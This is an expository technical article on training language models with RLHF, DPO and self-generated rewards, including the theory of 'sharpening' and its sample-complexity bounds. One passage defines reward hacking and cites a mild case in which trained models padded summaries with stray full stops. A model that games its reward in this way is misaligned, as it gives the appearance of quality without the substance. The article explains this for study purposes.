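# Reinforcement learning from a language model's own judgements in place of human labels: theory, evidence and limits

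## How RLHF works and where the model's own judgement can replace the human label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the second model predicts people will prefer. ChatGPT made the method famous, and developers still use it to help turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

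Collecting the comparisons takes time and money, so some researchers have the language model supply the judgement instead. They use its confidence in a response, the agreement among several of its attempts, or its answer when a prompt asks it to grade its own work. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that such training cannot create information the model lacks. But they start from the common observation that models are often better at checking a response than at producing a good one, and where this is true, the model's judgements can be used to improve its responses. It is much less clear how far a model can improve this way, and what happens where its judgement is wrong.

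### From human comparisons to a reward

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and an action is a complete response. The base model is the policy before the training under discussion, even if it was tuned earlier.

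The standard example of the pipeline is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors and first tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers the contractors had written to around 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

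The usual reason for having contractors rank answers instead of writing more of them is that comparing two responses is much easier than writing an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians). But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so any method that turns their choices into a reward has to allow for noise.

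The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person choosing $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change these chances, so comparisons can only reveal differences in reward.

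To estimate the scores, developers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train this reward model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The resulting model is imperfect, but it can also predict the choices of people who were not in its training data. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their contractors, the models predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors in the training data.

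### The objective and its exact solution

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT, one called proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy towards the high scorers. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y\sim\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

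The KL divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the base model, and grows as the policy puts probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses similar to those it was fitted on. It scores some other responses too highly, and optimisation will find them. When the training reward rises without a rise in the quality it stands for, this is called reward hacking. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) may have seen a mild case in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study. Their trained models often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the team removed before showing the summaries to people.

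This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put to good use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under the optimal policy $\pi^*$, each response's probability is its probability under the base model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

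An example shows how strongly $\beta$ matters. Suppose the base model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The probability of the right answer rises to 23% with $\beta = 1$, 86% with $\beta = 0.25$ and over 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. If the base model had given the right answer a probability of zero, no reward would have helped, because the solution only reweights answers the base model can already produce.

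Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

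$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the other, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. If people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the policy is flexible enough, DPO and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model have the same optimal policy $\pi^*$.

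### Where the label can change hands

People influence the reward at one point in this process, when they decide which response in a pair is $y_w$. The loss functions, the penalty and the exact solution stay the same if a model makes that decision instead. Liu and colleagues describe this swap as replacing the human probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ with a proxy from an AI model. A judge that outputs a number can also serve as $r(x,y)$ directly, without any comparisons.

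The solution also holds when the reward is wrong. If a mistaken judge in the example above gave the reward of 1 to the wrong answer, then at $\beta = 0.25$ the right answer's probability would fall from 10% to 0.2%.

A self-reward is a score computed only from the policy or its base model, with no outside label or check. The simplest is the log-probability of the response:

$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \sum_h \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_h \mid x, y_{<h}),$$

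where $y_h$ is the $h$-th token and $y_{<h}$ everything before it. Huang and colleagues use this one for their theory of sharpening, the movement of probability towards responses that the base model already scores highest. It measures confidence and nothing else, so a falsehood that the base model finds very likely earns a high reward. Length matters too. No term in the sum is above zero, so long responses tend to score lower unless one corrects for it.

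Agreement among samples is another measure of confidence, for questions with a short final answer. The policy answers the same question $N$ times, and the majority-vote reward is

$$r(x,y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_i \text{ ends in the most common final answer among } y_1,\dots,y_N, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If five of a model's eight attempts at a sum give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, the five get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, whatever the correct answer is. This method suits arithmetic but is no use for a letter of condolence, because no two attempts will match.

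The remaining self-rewards come from asking the model in words to judge a response. A language model in this role is called a judge, and a self-judge if it is also the policy. Lee and colleagues told their judge that it was an expert rater and asked for a score from 1 (useless and dishonest) to 10 (perfectly helpful and honest). They averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, $s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid x, y)$, instead of using the single score it would write. They then rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge assigns probability 0.5 to each of 7 and 8, the score is 7.5 before rescaling. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave their judge a criterion for each of five points: one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert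 answer with nothing superfluous.

A judge can also compare two responses, as a human labeller would. In their simplest prompt, Lee and colleagues showed the judge a text with two summaries and asked for "1" or "2", then used the probabilities of those two tokens as the label. When they swapped the summaries, PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three Google models they tried as judges, picked the same position again in 56% of pairs, and the largest, PaLM 2 L, did so in 18%. To reduce this position bias, they asked twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. The comparison prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also tells the judge to ignore order, length and the assistants' names.

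Finally, the prompt can contain a written principle for the judge to apply. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) turned each pair of responses into a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle drawn from a list of about ten. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives "Is the answer truthful?" as a typical principle. A minimal prompt would show a conversation with responses (A) and (B) and ask which is more truthful.

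Log-probability and agreement between samples can be computed from ordinary sampling, but neither lets developers specify what a good response is. Prompted verdicts do, but they depend on the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best wording raised agreement with human labels by less than two percentage points over the simplest, which is reassuring. But adding eight worked examples to the detailed summarisation prompt cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%, a drop that could only be detected by comparison with human labels.

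### Frozen, updated and separate judges

A frozen judge is a copy of the policy that stays fixed while the policy trains. The reward is then a fixed function, so the exact solution above applies unchanged. Huang and colleagues' log-probability reward is of this kind because it always refers to the base model. Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful dialogue also used a frozen judge, which was the same saved version of PaLM 2 XS as the starting policy. Their "same-size" experiment on summarisation comes close to self-judgement but, as they note, doesn't fully qualify, because the judge had general instruction tuning while the policy had been tuned on Reddit summaries.

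If the judge is updated, it changes along with the policy. In Yuan and colleagues' procedure, each model scores its own responses, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the next model, which does the scoring in the next round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) has a simpler version, in which the reward is the response's log-probability under the current policy and the reference model is also reset every round. The exact solution still describes the target within each round, but the target changes between rounds. Over successive rounds, the judge might improve or its errors might compound.

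A separate judge is a different model from the one being trained, often a larger one. Training on preference labels from any AI model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which includes self-judgement, though most RLAIF uses other kinds of judge. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 L to label data for a PaLM 2 XS policy, and they remark that fitting a reward model to such labels is a form of distillation, the transfer of knowledge from one model to another. Success with this setup is little evidence that the small model could have taught itself. On summarisation, PaLM 2 L agreed with human preferences 78.0% of the time and PaLM 2 XS only 62.7%, where guessing would give 50% and human labellers agree with each other 73–77% of the time. These are 2023 models and current ones judge better, but the distinction between self-judgement and a separate judge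 still applies, and it is not always observed in papers with "self" in the title.

### What people still supply

People still shape the training when they no longer provide the labels. They choose the prompts, which determine the range of things the policy practises. Bai and colleagues took their harmlessness prompts from conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to bait a model into bad behaviour. People also write the principles or the scoring rubric. Rubrics can be very specific. Lambert prints one that requires a response about a museum exhibition to include exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period.

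Human input through seed examples is easy to overlook. Yuan and colleagues began with 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of scoring, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings. The new prompts in later rounds came from Llama 2-Chat, which had itself been trained with RLHF. To decide when to stop training, the team chose among saved versions of the policy by having Claude 2, another company's model, compare their responses on 253 test prompts.

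The base model has also already learned from human data. Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness, but they started from an assistant trained by RLHF on human judgements of helpfulness, and they kept those helpfulness labels in later training. Even a model without RLHF training has learned from text that people wrote, much of which consists of people judging things. So "no human labels" is best taken to mean no new human labels for the step in question.

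### Why developers want the swap

The most obvious reason to replace human labels with a model's is that they cost less. Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a GPT-4 label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The gap has since widened, as Lambert puts a human label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and a frontier model's label at under one cent. Using log-probability costs even less, because no model has to generate a second text.

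Using a model's judgements also makes it faster to change the goal of training. With RLHF, a developer has to collect new human labels, whereas Bai and colleagues could edit a principle and run the judge again.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. That may not be a good trade for training, because noise tends to average out over thousands of labels, but a consistent bias does not, and the policy will learn to exploit it. Lambert also notes that models favour their own responses over other models'. This bias matters less for a self-judge, which usually sees only its own responses, but a self-judge is likely to share the policy's blind spots, whereas a separate judge may have different ones.

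The most ambitious reason for using a model's own judgement concerns tasks that people judge poorly. Yuan and colleagues argue that a reward model built on human preferences may be limited by human ability, and that training a model beyond that level will need better feedback than people can give. Bai and colleagues make a similar case, provided that the supervisor's abilities keep pace with those of the model it supervises and that it stays true to the goals people intended. A model that judges itself meets the first condition almost automatically, at least if its judging improves as fast as its answering. The second is harder to check, especially on these tasks, where nobody has reliable labels to compare its judgements with.

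## Theory of a single round: what training on the model's own confidence converges to

In December 2024, Huang and colleagues worked out exactly which policy training converges to when the judge is frozen and the reward is the log-probability of a response. They presented the analysis at the machine-learning conference ICLR the following year. Deriving the policy takes one line of algebra, and most of the paper is about how many samples a training algorithm needs to reach it.

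### Where the improvement comes from

Self-training cannot add information to a model, by a result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) analyses the simplest case, in which a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, and the expected change is zero. Training on a response makes it more likely and the others less likely, but the model samples each response in proportion to its current probability, so these changes cancel on average. The usual training loop did make the model in that study more confident, because the sampler cut off unlikely tokens and training went over the same answers twice. With exact sampling and a single pass, the model's average uncertainty stayed flat.

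So any reliable gain has to come from selecting some responses over others, and the model can only select well if it has information that its samples don't show. Huang and colleagues use an older term for this, "hidden knowledge". Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easy, but finding the two factors from 8,633 is much harder. Similarly, a model may be able to recognise a good response without being able to produce one quickly. Self-training then reduces the computation needed to use information the model already has.

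Checking a response's log-probability is much easier than finding the most likely response. We can score a response by running the model over it once and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most likely response by brute force would require scoring every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens.

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at every step, takes little compute but can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model's responses are two tokens long, and the first token is A with probability 60% or B with probability 40%. After A, ten second tokens are equally likely, so each response that starts with A has a probability of 6%. After B, one second token has a probability of 90% and another 10%, so the two responses that start with B have probabilities of 36% and 4%. Greedy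 decoding picks A first and therefore produces a 6% response instead of the 36% one.

Huang and colleagues prove that finding a model's most likely response is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. No fast method therefore works for every model, unless all of those problems can be solved quickly too. The proof starts from max-cut, the known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. They construct a model with a two-token vocabulary, where each token in turn assigns one point to a group and the probability of a later token rises with the number of links between the groups. The most likely response of this model is a solution to max-cut.

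This is a worst-case result about a purpose-built model, so it doesn't show that the most likely answer to an ordinary question is hard to find. But it explains how training could help at all. The developer runs the search once, on the training prompts, and the trained policy can then produce such responses without searching.

### The policy that training converges to

The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, this factor is itself a power of the base probability:

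$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Training raises every response's probability to the power $1 + 1/\beta$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the exponent grows, and in the limit all the probability goes to the response that was most likely before training. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, point out that other researchers had already sampled from this power distribution, without any training, to get better answers from a base model.

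Suppose three possible responses have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$ the exponent is 3, so the new probabilities are proportional to 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. If a person instead gives a reward of 1 to the second response and 0 to the others, training multiplies the second response's probability by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ before rescaling.

| Response | Base model | Self-reward, β = 0.5 | Self-reward, β = 0.1 | Human reward for the second, β = 0.5 |
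|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.996 | 0.17 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.76 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.00004 | 0.07 |

If the first response is right, the self-reward raises accuracy from 50% to 78% without any labels. If the second is right, the same training cuts accuracy from 30% to 17%, whereas the human reward would have raised it to 76%. Rewarding log-probability widens the gaps between responses but never changes their order, and reducing $\beta$ widens the gaps further.

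This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random by applying the power to one token at a time. The formula above applies it to whole responses. In the two-token example, applying an exponent of 3 to the first token alone raises A from 60% to 77%. Applying it to whole responses instead raises B from 40% to 96%, because B leads to one highly probable response, while A leads to ten less likely ones. Tomihari and Sato prove more generally that, compared with lowering the temperature, sharpening whole responses favours tokens after which the model is more certain how to continue. No adjustment to one token at a time can reproduce this without information about what comes later.

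### How sharp is sharp enough

Exact convergence to the favourite would need an infinite exponent, so Huang and colleagues define an approximate version. Write $y^*(x)$ for the base model's most likely response to the prompt $x$. A trained policy $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,\hat\pi(y^*(x) \mid x) \ge 1 - \delta\,\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon,$$

where the prompts $x$ come from a fixed distribution. A policy with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.4$, for example, gives the favourite a probability of at least 60% on at least 95% of prompts. If several responses tie for first place, $y^*(x)$ stands for all of them together.

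The value of $\delta$ need not be tiny, because greedy decoding always finds a response whose probability is above 1/2. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, each of which is at most 1, so the product can't exceed any one of them. Every token in such a response must therefore have a probability above 1/2, given the tokens before it. That makes it the most likely token at its step, so greedy decoding picks it.

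In the two-token example, the favourite starts with a probability of 36% and greedy decoding misses it. After training with $\beta = 0.5$, its probability is 95% and greedy decoding finds it. In general, training only has to raise the favourite's probability above 1/2 to guarantee that greedy decoding will find it. No lower threshold works for every model, because greedy decoding fails for some models whose favourite has a probability at or just below 1/2.

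### Coverage

An algorithm that learns from samples cannot easily learn to produce a response it never sees. How often the favourite turns up among the base model's samples is therefore central to the cost, and Huang and colleagues measure it with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

For a single prompt, $1/\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)$ is the average number of samples needed to draw the favourite once. $C_{\text{cov}}$ averages this number over prompts, so a low coefficient means good coverage.

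Long responses can make the coefficient enormous. Suppose the favourite is 100 tokens long and the base model gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.9. The model is confident at every step, yet the whole response has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 37,600. Raising the token probabilities to 0.99 brings this to better than 1 in 3, but at 1,000 tokens it is back to about 1 in 23,000. (Greedy decoding would find these particular favourites, because each token is the top choice. An algorithm restricted to ordinary samples would not have that help.)

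Because the coefficient averages reciprocals of probabilities, a few prompts where the favourite is improbable can dominate it. If the favourite has a probability of 1/2 on 99 prompts and 1 in 37,600 on the hundredth, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is about 378, even though drawing the favourite takes only two samples on average for each of the first 99.

The definition is strict because it counts only the single most likely wording, while most answers have many good paraphrases. Huang and colleagues also prove versions of their theorems in which every response whose probability is within a chosen factor of the maximum counts, which lowers the coefficient. If the factor is 1/2, any response at least half as likely as the most likely one counts, which would include only some of the paraphrases.

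### A lower limit on the number of samples

Huang and colleagues compare algorithms by the total number of responses they sample from the base model. Each algorithm draws $n$ prompts and samples $N$ responses to each, so the total is $m = nN$. It has access to the probability of every response it samples, but not to the model's internals.

The algorithm also has a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, such as all the settings of a neural network's weights, and $\log|\Pi|$ measures how rich that set is. The lower bound then states that for some sets of models with coverage coefficients of at most about $C$, any algorithm that gets the favourite above 1/2 on all but a share $\epsilon$ of prompts needs at least

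$$m \;\gtrsim\; \frac{C \log|\Pi|}{\epsilon^2\,\big(1 + \log(C/\epsilon)\big)}$$

samples, where $\gtrsim$ leaves out a constant factor.

The proof uses a set of models chosen to make learning hard. One prompt comes up most of the time and has only one possible response, so there is nothing to learn from it. The other $d$ prompts have a total probability of about $\epsilon$. Each has $M$ possible responses, one of which is about twice as likely as any other, and the most likely response differs from model to model. An algorithm has to draw about $M$ responses to a prompt to find the most likely one. A coverage coefficient of $C$ allows $M$ to be about $C/\epsilon$, so the algorithm needs about $dC/\epsilon$ samples from the $d$ rare prompts. Only a fraction $\epsilon$ of all samples come from these prompts, so the total needed is about $dC/\epsilon^2$. This is the bound above, since $\log|\Pi|$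 in this construction is about $d(1 + \log(C/\epsilon))$.

Ignoring constant factors, $C = 10$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ give a million samples, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples that number. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* adapts the same construction for its theory of repeated rounds.

One factor of $1/\epsilon$ comes from drawing $N$ samples for every uninformative prompt. An algorithm that can stop early on those prompts avoids this factor, and Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for such algorithms that grows with $1/\epsilon$ instead of $1/\epsilon^2$.

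### Fine-tuning on the best of N samples

The simpler of the two training methods they analyse is to sample $N$ responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest log-probability, and fine-tune the model on the kept responses. If the model's most likely response is among the $N$ samples, the method always keeps it.

If the favourite has probability $p$, the chance of missing it in $N$ draws is $(1-p)^N$, which is at most $e^{-pN}$, so $N = 3/p$ draws give at least a 95% chance of seeing it. That means 30 samples when $p$ is 0.1 and about 113,000 when $p$ is 1 in 37,600. Because $1/p$ averages $C_{\text{cov}}$ over prompts, it exceeds $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ on at most a share $\epsilon$ of them. So if the algorithm sets $N$ to a small multiple of $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$, it can fail only on prompts that the definition allows it to get wrong.

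Imitating the selected responses well enough takes about $\log|\Pi|/(\delta\epsilon)$ prompts. Multiplying the two numbers gives the total:

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, \log(|\Pi|/\rho)\, \log(1/\delta)}{\delta\, \epsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the chance that the whole procedure fails through bad luck. For a fixed $\delta$ this matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no algorithm of this kind can do much better.

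An adaptive version improves on this by choosing $N$ separately for each prompt. It stops after $k$ draws once the best response so far has a probability of at least $\mu/k$, where $\mu = \ln(2/\delta)$, or about 3 when $\delta = 0.1$. If the best response has a probability of 0.5, the algorithm can stop after six draws, because anything more likely would almost certainly have turned up by then. If the best has a probability of 0.01, it continues to 300 draws. Stopping adaptively saves a factor of $1/\epsilon$ and matches the lower bound for algorithms that can stop early.

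### The DPO version and its margin

The second method follows RLHF more closely and uses a variant of DPO. For each prompt it samples two responses, $y$ and $y'$, from the base model. Ordinary DPO uses only the label that marks one of them as better. Here the algorithm knows the exact reward of both, so it can fit the size of the difference. It minimises the sum over all pairs of

$$\Big(\beta\,[\,g(y) - g(y')\,] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\big]\Big)^2,$$

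where $g(y) = \log\pi(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ as before. The loss is zero for every pair when $\pi$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}^{1+1/\beta}$, the target derived above.

The guarantee for this method also requires that, for every prompt, the favourite be at least $1 + \gamma$ times as likely as any response that doesn't tie with it, for some margin $\gamma > 0$. Suppose the margin between the top two responses is only 1%. An exponent of 3 raises the ratio from 1.01 to 1.03, which is far too little to get the favourite's probability above 1/2. Making the favourite 19 times as likely as its rival takes an exponent of nearly 300, or a $\beta$ of about 0.0034, and the algorithm then has to fit tiny differences in reward very accurately. Selecting the best of $N$ avoids this problem, because whenever both responses are in the batch, it picks the more likely one, however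 small the difference.

With the margin condition, and $\beta$ of the order of $\gamma\delta\epsilon$ or smaller, Huang and colleagues prove that the DPO version succeeds with

$$m = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_{\text{conc}}\, \log^3(C_{\text{loss}}|\Pi|/\rho)}{\gamma^2\, \delta^2\, \epsilon^2}\right)$$

samples, where the tilde hides further logarithmic factors. $C_{\text{conc}}$ is a coverage coefficient that has to hold for every policy in the set $\Pi$, so it is at least as large as $C_{\text{cov}}$. $C_{\text{loss}}$ controls how widely the rewards can range and is at least the number of possible responses.

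In theory, the DPO version is worse in nearly every respect. Its bound has the same dependence on $\epsilon$, but it scales with $1/\delta^2$, compared with $1/\delta$ for fine-tuning on the best of $N$. At $\delta = 0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and 100. At $\delta = 0.4$, which is sharp enough for greedy decoding, they are about 6 and 2.5, and Huang and colleagues reasonably treat the difference as unimportant. The margin matters more, since a margin of 1% multiplies the bound by 10,000.

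Huang and colleagues also regard the dependence on $C_{\text{loss}}$ as mild because it is only logarithmic. But the bound cubes the logarithm of the number of possible responses, and that logarithm grows in proportion to response length. For 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm is about 1,150 and its cube about 1.5 billion. This figure is not a forecast of what DPO needs in practice. Huang and colleagues suspect that the bound is pessimistic, and a loose upper bound does not mean that the algorithm is bad.

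### Exploration can remove the coverage term

The two methods described so far draw all their samples from the base model. Reinforcement learning can also sample from the policy as it changes, which can avoid the coverage problem when the model's probabilities follow a pattern.

Huang and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm called XPO (exploratory preference optimization). At each step, it draws one response from the current policy and one from the base model, adds the pair to its data, and refits the policy. The objective is the squared loss of the DPO version plus a bonus for policies that give less probability to the base model's samples. The bonus steers the search towards responses that the base model rarely produces. The algorithm detects any that score badly by sampling them and computing their rewards.

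The bound on the number of samples now depends on the margin and the sequential extrapolation coefficient (SEC), and no longer on the coverage coefficient. The SEC measures roughly how many times the scores the algorithm has already collected can fail to predict the next one.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Total samples, leaving out logarithms and the size of Π | Needs a margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
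| Best of N | about $C_{\text{cov}}/\epsilon$ | $C_{\text{cov}}/(\delta\epsilon^2)$ | No |
| Adaptive best of N, one favourite per prompt | varies | $C_{\text{cov}}/(\delta\epsilon)$ | No |
| DPO version | 2 | $C_{\text{conc}}/(\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2)$ | Yes |
| XPO | 2 | $\text{SEC}/(\gamma^2\delta^2\epsilon^2)$ | Yes |

The clearest case is the linear softmax model, in which $d$ numbers $\phi(x,y)$ describe each response and the probabilities are

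$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\langle \phi(x,y), \theta\rangle\big).$$

The parameter $\theta$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Differences in log-probability are therefore linear in the features, so the scores of little more than $d$ suitably varied responses determine the scores of all the others. An algorithm can thus work out which response is the favourite without having drawn it. The SEC for these models is about $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

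Huang and colleagues give an example in which the difference is exponential. The possible responses are well-separated points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. The base model's most likely response is at most $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as any other. With a million responses, its probability is at most 7.4 in a million, so it takes at least about 135,000 samples on average to draw it once. The number of samples needed for fine-tuning on the best of $N$ therefore grows exponentially with $d$, while the number XPO needs grows only polynomially. The margin condition holds comfortably because the points are far enough apart.

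This result doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to the worst set of models, because it relies on a rather special set. Huang and colleagues admit that the linear case is stylised, since anyone who knew $\theta$ could sharpen the model without training by multiplying $\theta$ by $1 + 1/\beta$. The result is interesting only because XPO has no access to $\theta$.

Saving samples also isn't the same as saving computation. XPO's bonus makes its objective non-convex, so ordinary optimisation may get stuck. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, note that nobody knows how to minimise it in polynomial time, even for linear softmax models. Foster and Rohatgi also worked on the sharpening paper. In the new one, they and Mhammedi study rewards that come from outside the model and show that an algorithm can avoid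 paying for poor coverage in reward labels but not in running time. Any algorithm that works by sampling from the models needs a number of draws at least of the order of

$$\min\big\{C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\big\},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is a closely related coefficient for the best policy. They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few labels and whose running time is polynomial in the coverage coefficient.

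The theorem concerns an unknown outside reward, so it doesn't settle what happens with a self-reward. Still, it makes the exploration result somewhat less appealing. Needing fewer human labels is valuable even if the computation is heavy, but self-reward labels are easy to get, and sharpening was meant to save computation.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Every guarantee above for a trained policy assumes realizability, meaning that the set $\Pi$ contains the policy that training aims for. Huang and colleagues give a small example where this fails. The model writes two tokens, and its features for the first position don't distinguish token 1 from token 2, so it must always give them equal probability. After token 2 the next token is nearly certain, and after token 1 it is uniformly distributed. The base model therefore has a clear favourite, which starts with token 2. But no setting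 of the parameters can give that response a probability above 1/2, so training can't get it over the threshold.

Large neural networks are far more flexible than this, and the example may have no practical counterpart. But it shows an advantage of leaving the weights unchanged. Sampling $N$ responses at inference time and returning the most likely one needs no realizability assumption, though it requires generating $N$ samples every time.

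The theorems also assume that the optimiser finds the exact best policy in $\Pi$. Their bounds depend on the size of $\Pi$, which makes the numbers useless as practical estimates. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ settings, so $\log|\Pi|$ could be nearly 80 billion. At $\delta = 0.4$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula for fine-tuning on the best of $N$ would then give about two trillion prompts, ignoring constants. Tomihari and Sato used 500 prompts to train a 7-billion-parameter model on samples from its own sharpened distribution, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 51% to 64%. The formulas are more useful as a guide to what makes sharpening harder, such as rare favourites and near ties.

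The margin condition is doubtful for open-ended writing. "The meeting is on Tuesday" and "The meeting's on Tuesday" may be almost equally likely, and a long response has very many such variants. Treating near ties as equivalent and selecting the best of $N$ both help. A clear margin is more plausible for a mathematical answer that is a single number, but the theorems apply to the whole response, including the working.

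The assumption that matters most in practice is that the self-reward is log-probability. Developers more often use majority votes or prompted verdicts, which can give the highest reward to quite different responses. Suppose that in the two-token example the ten responses starting with A all reach the same answer in different ways. That answer has a 60% probability and would normally win a majority vote. Training at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise its probability to about 92% with the majority-vote reward, but cut it to about 4% with the log-probability reward, because the single most likely response starts with B.

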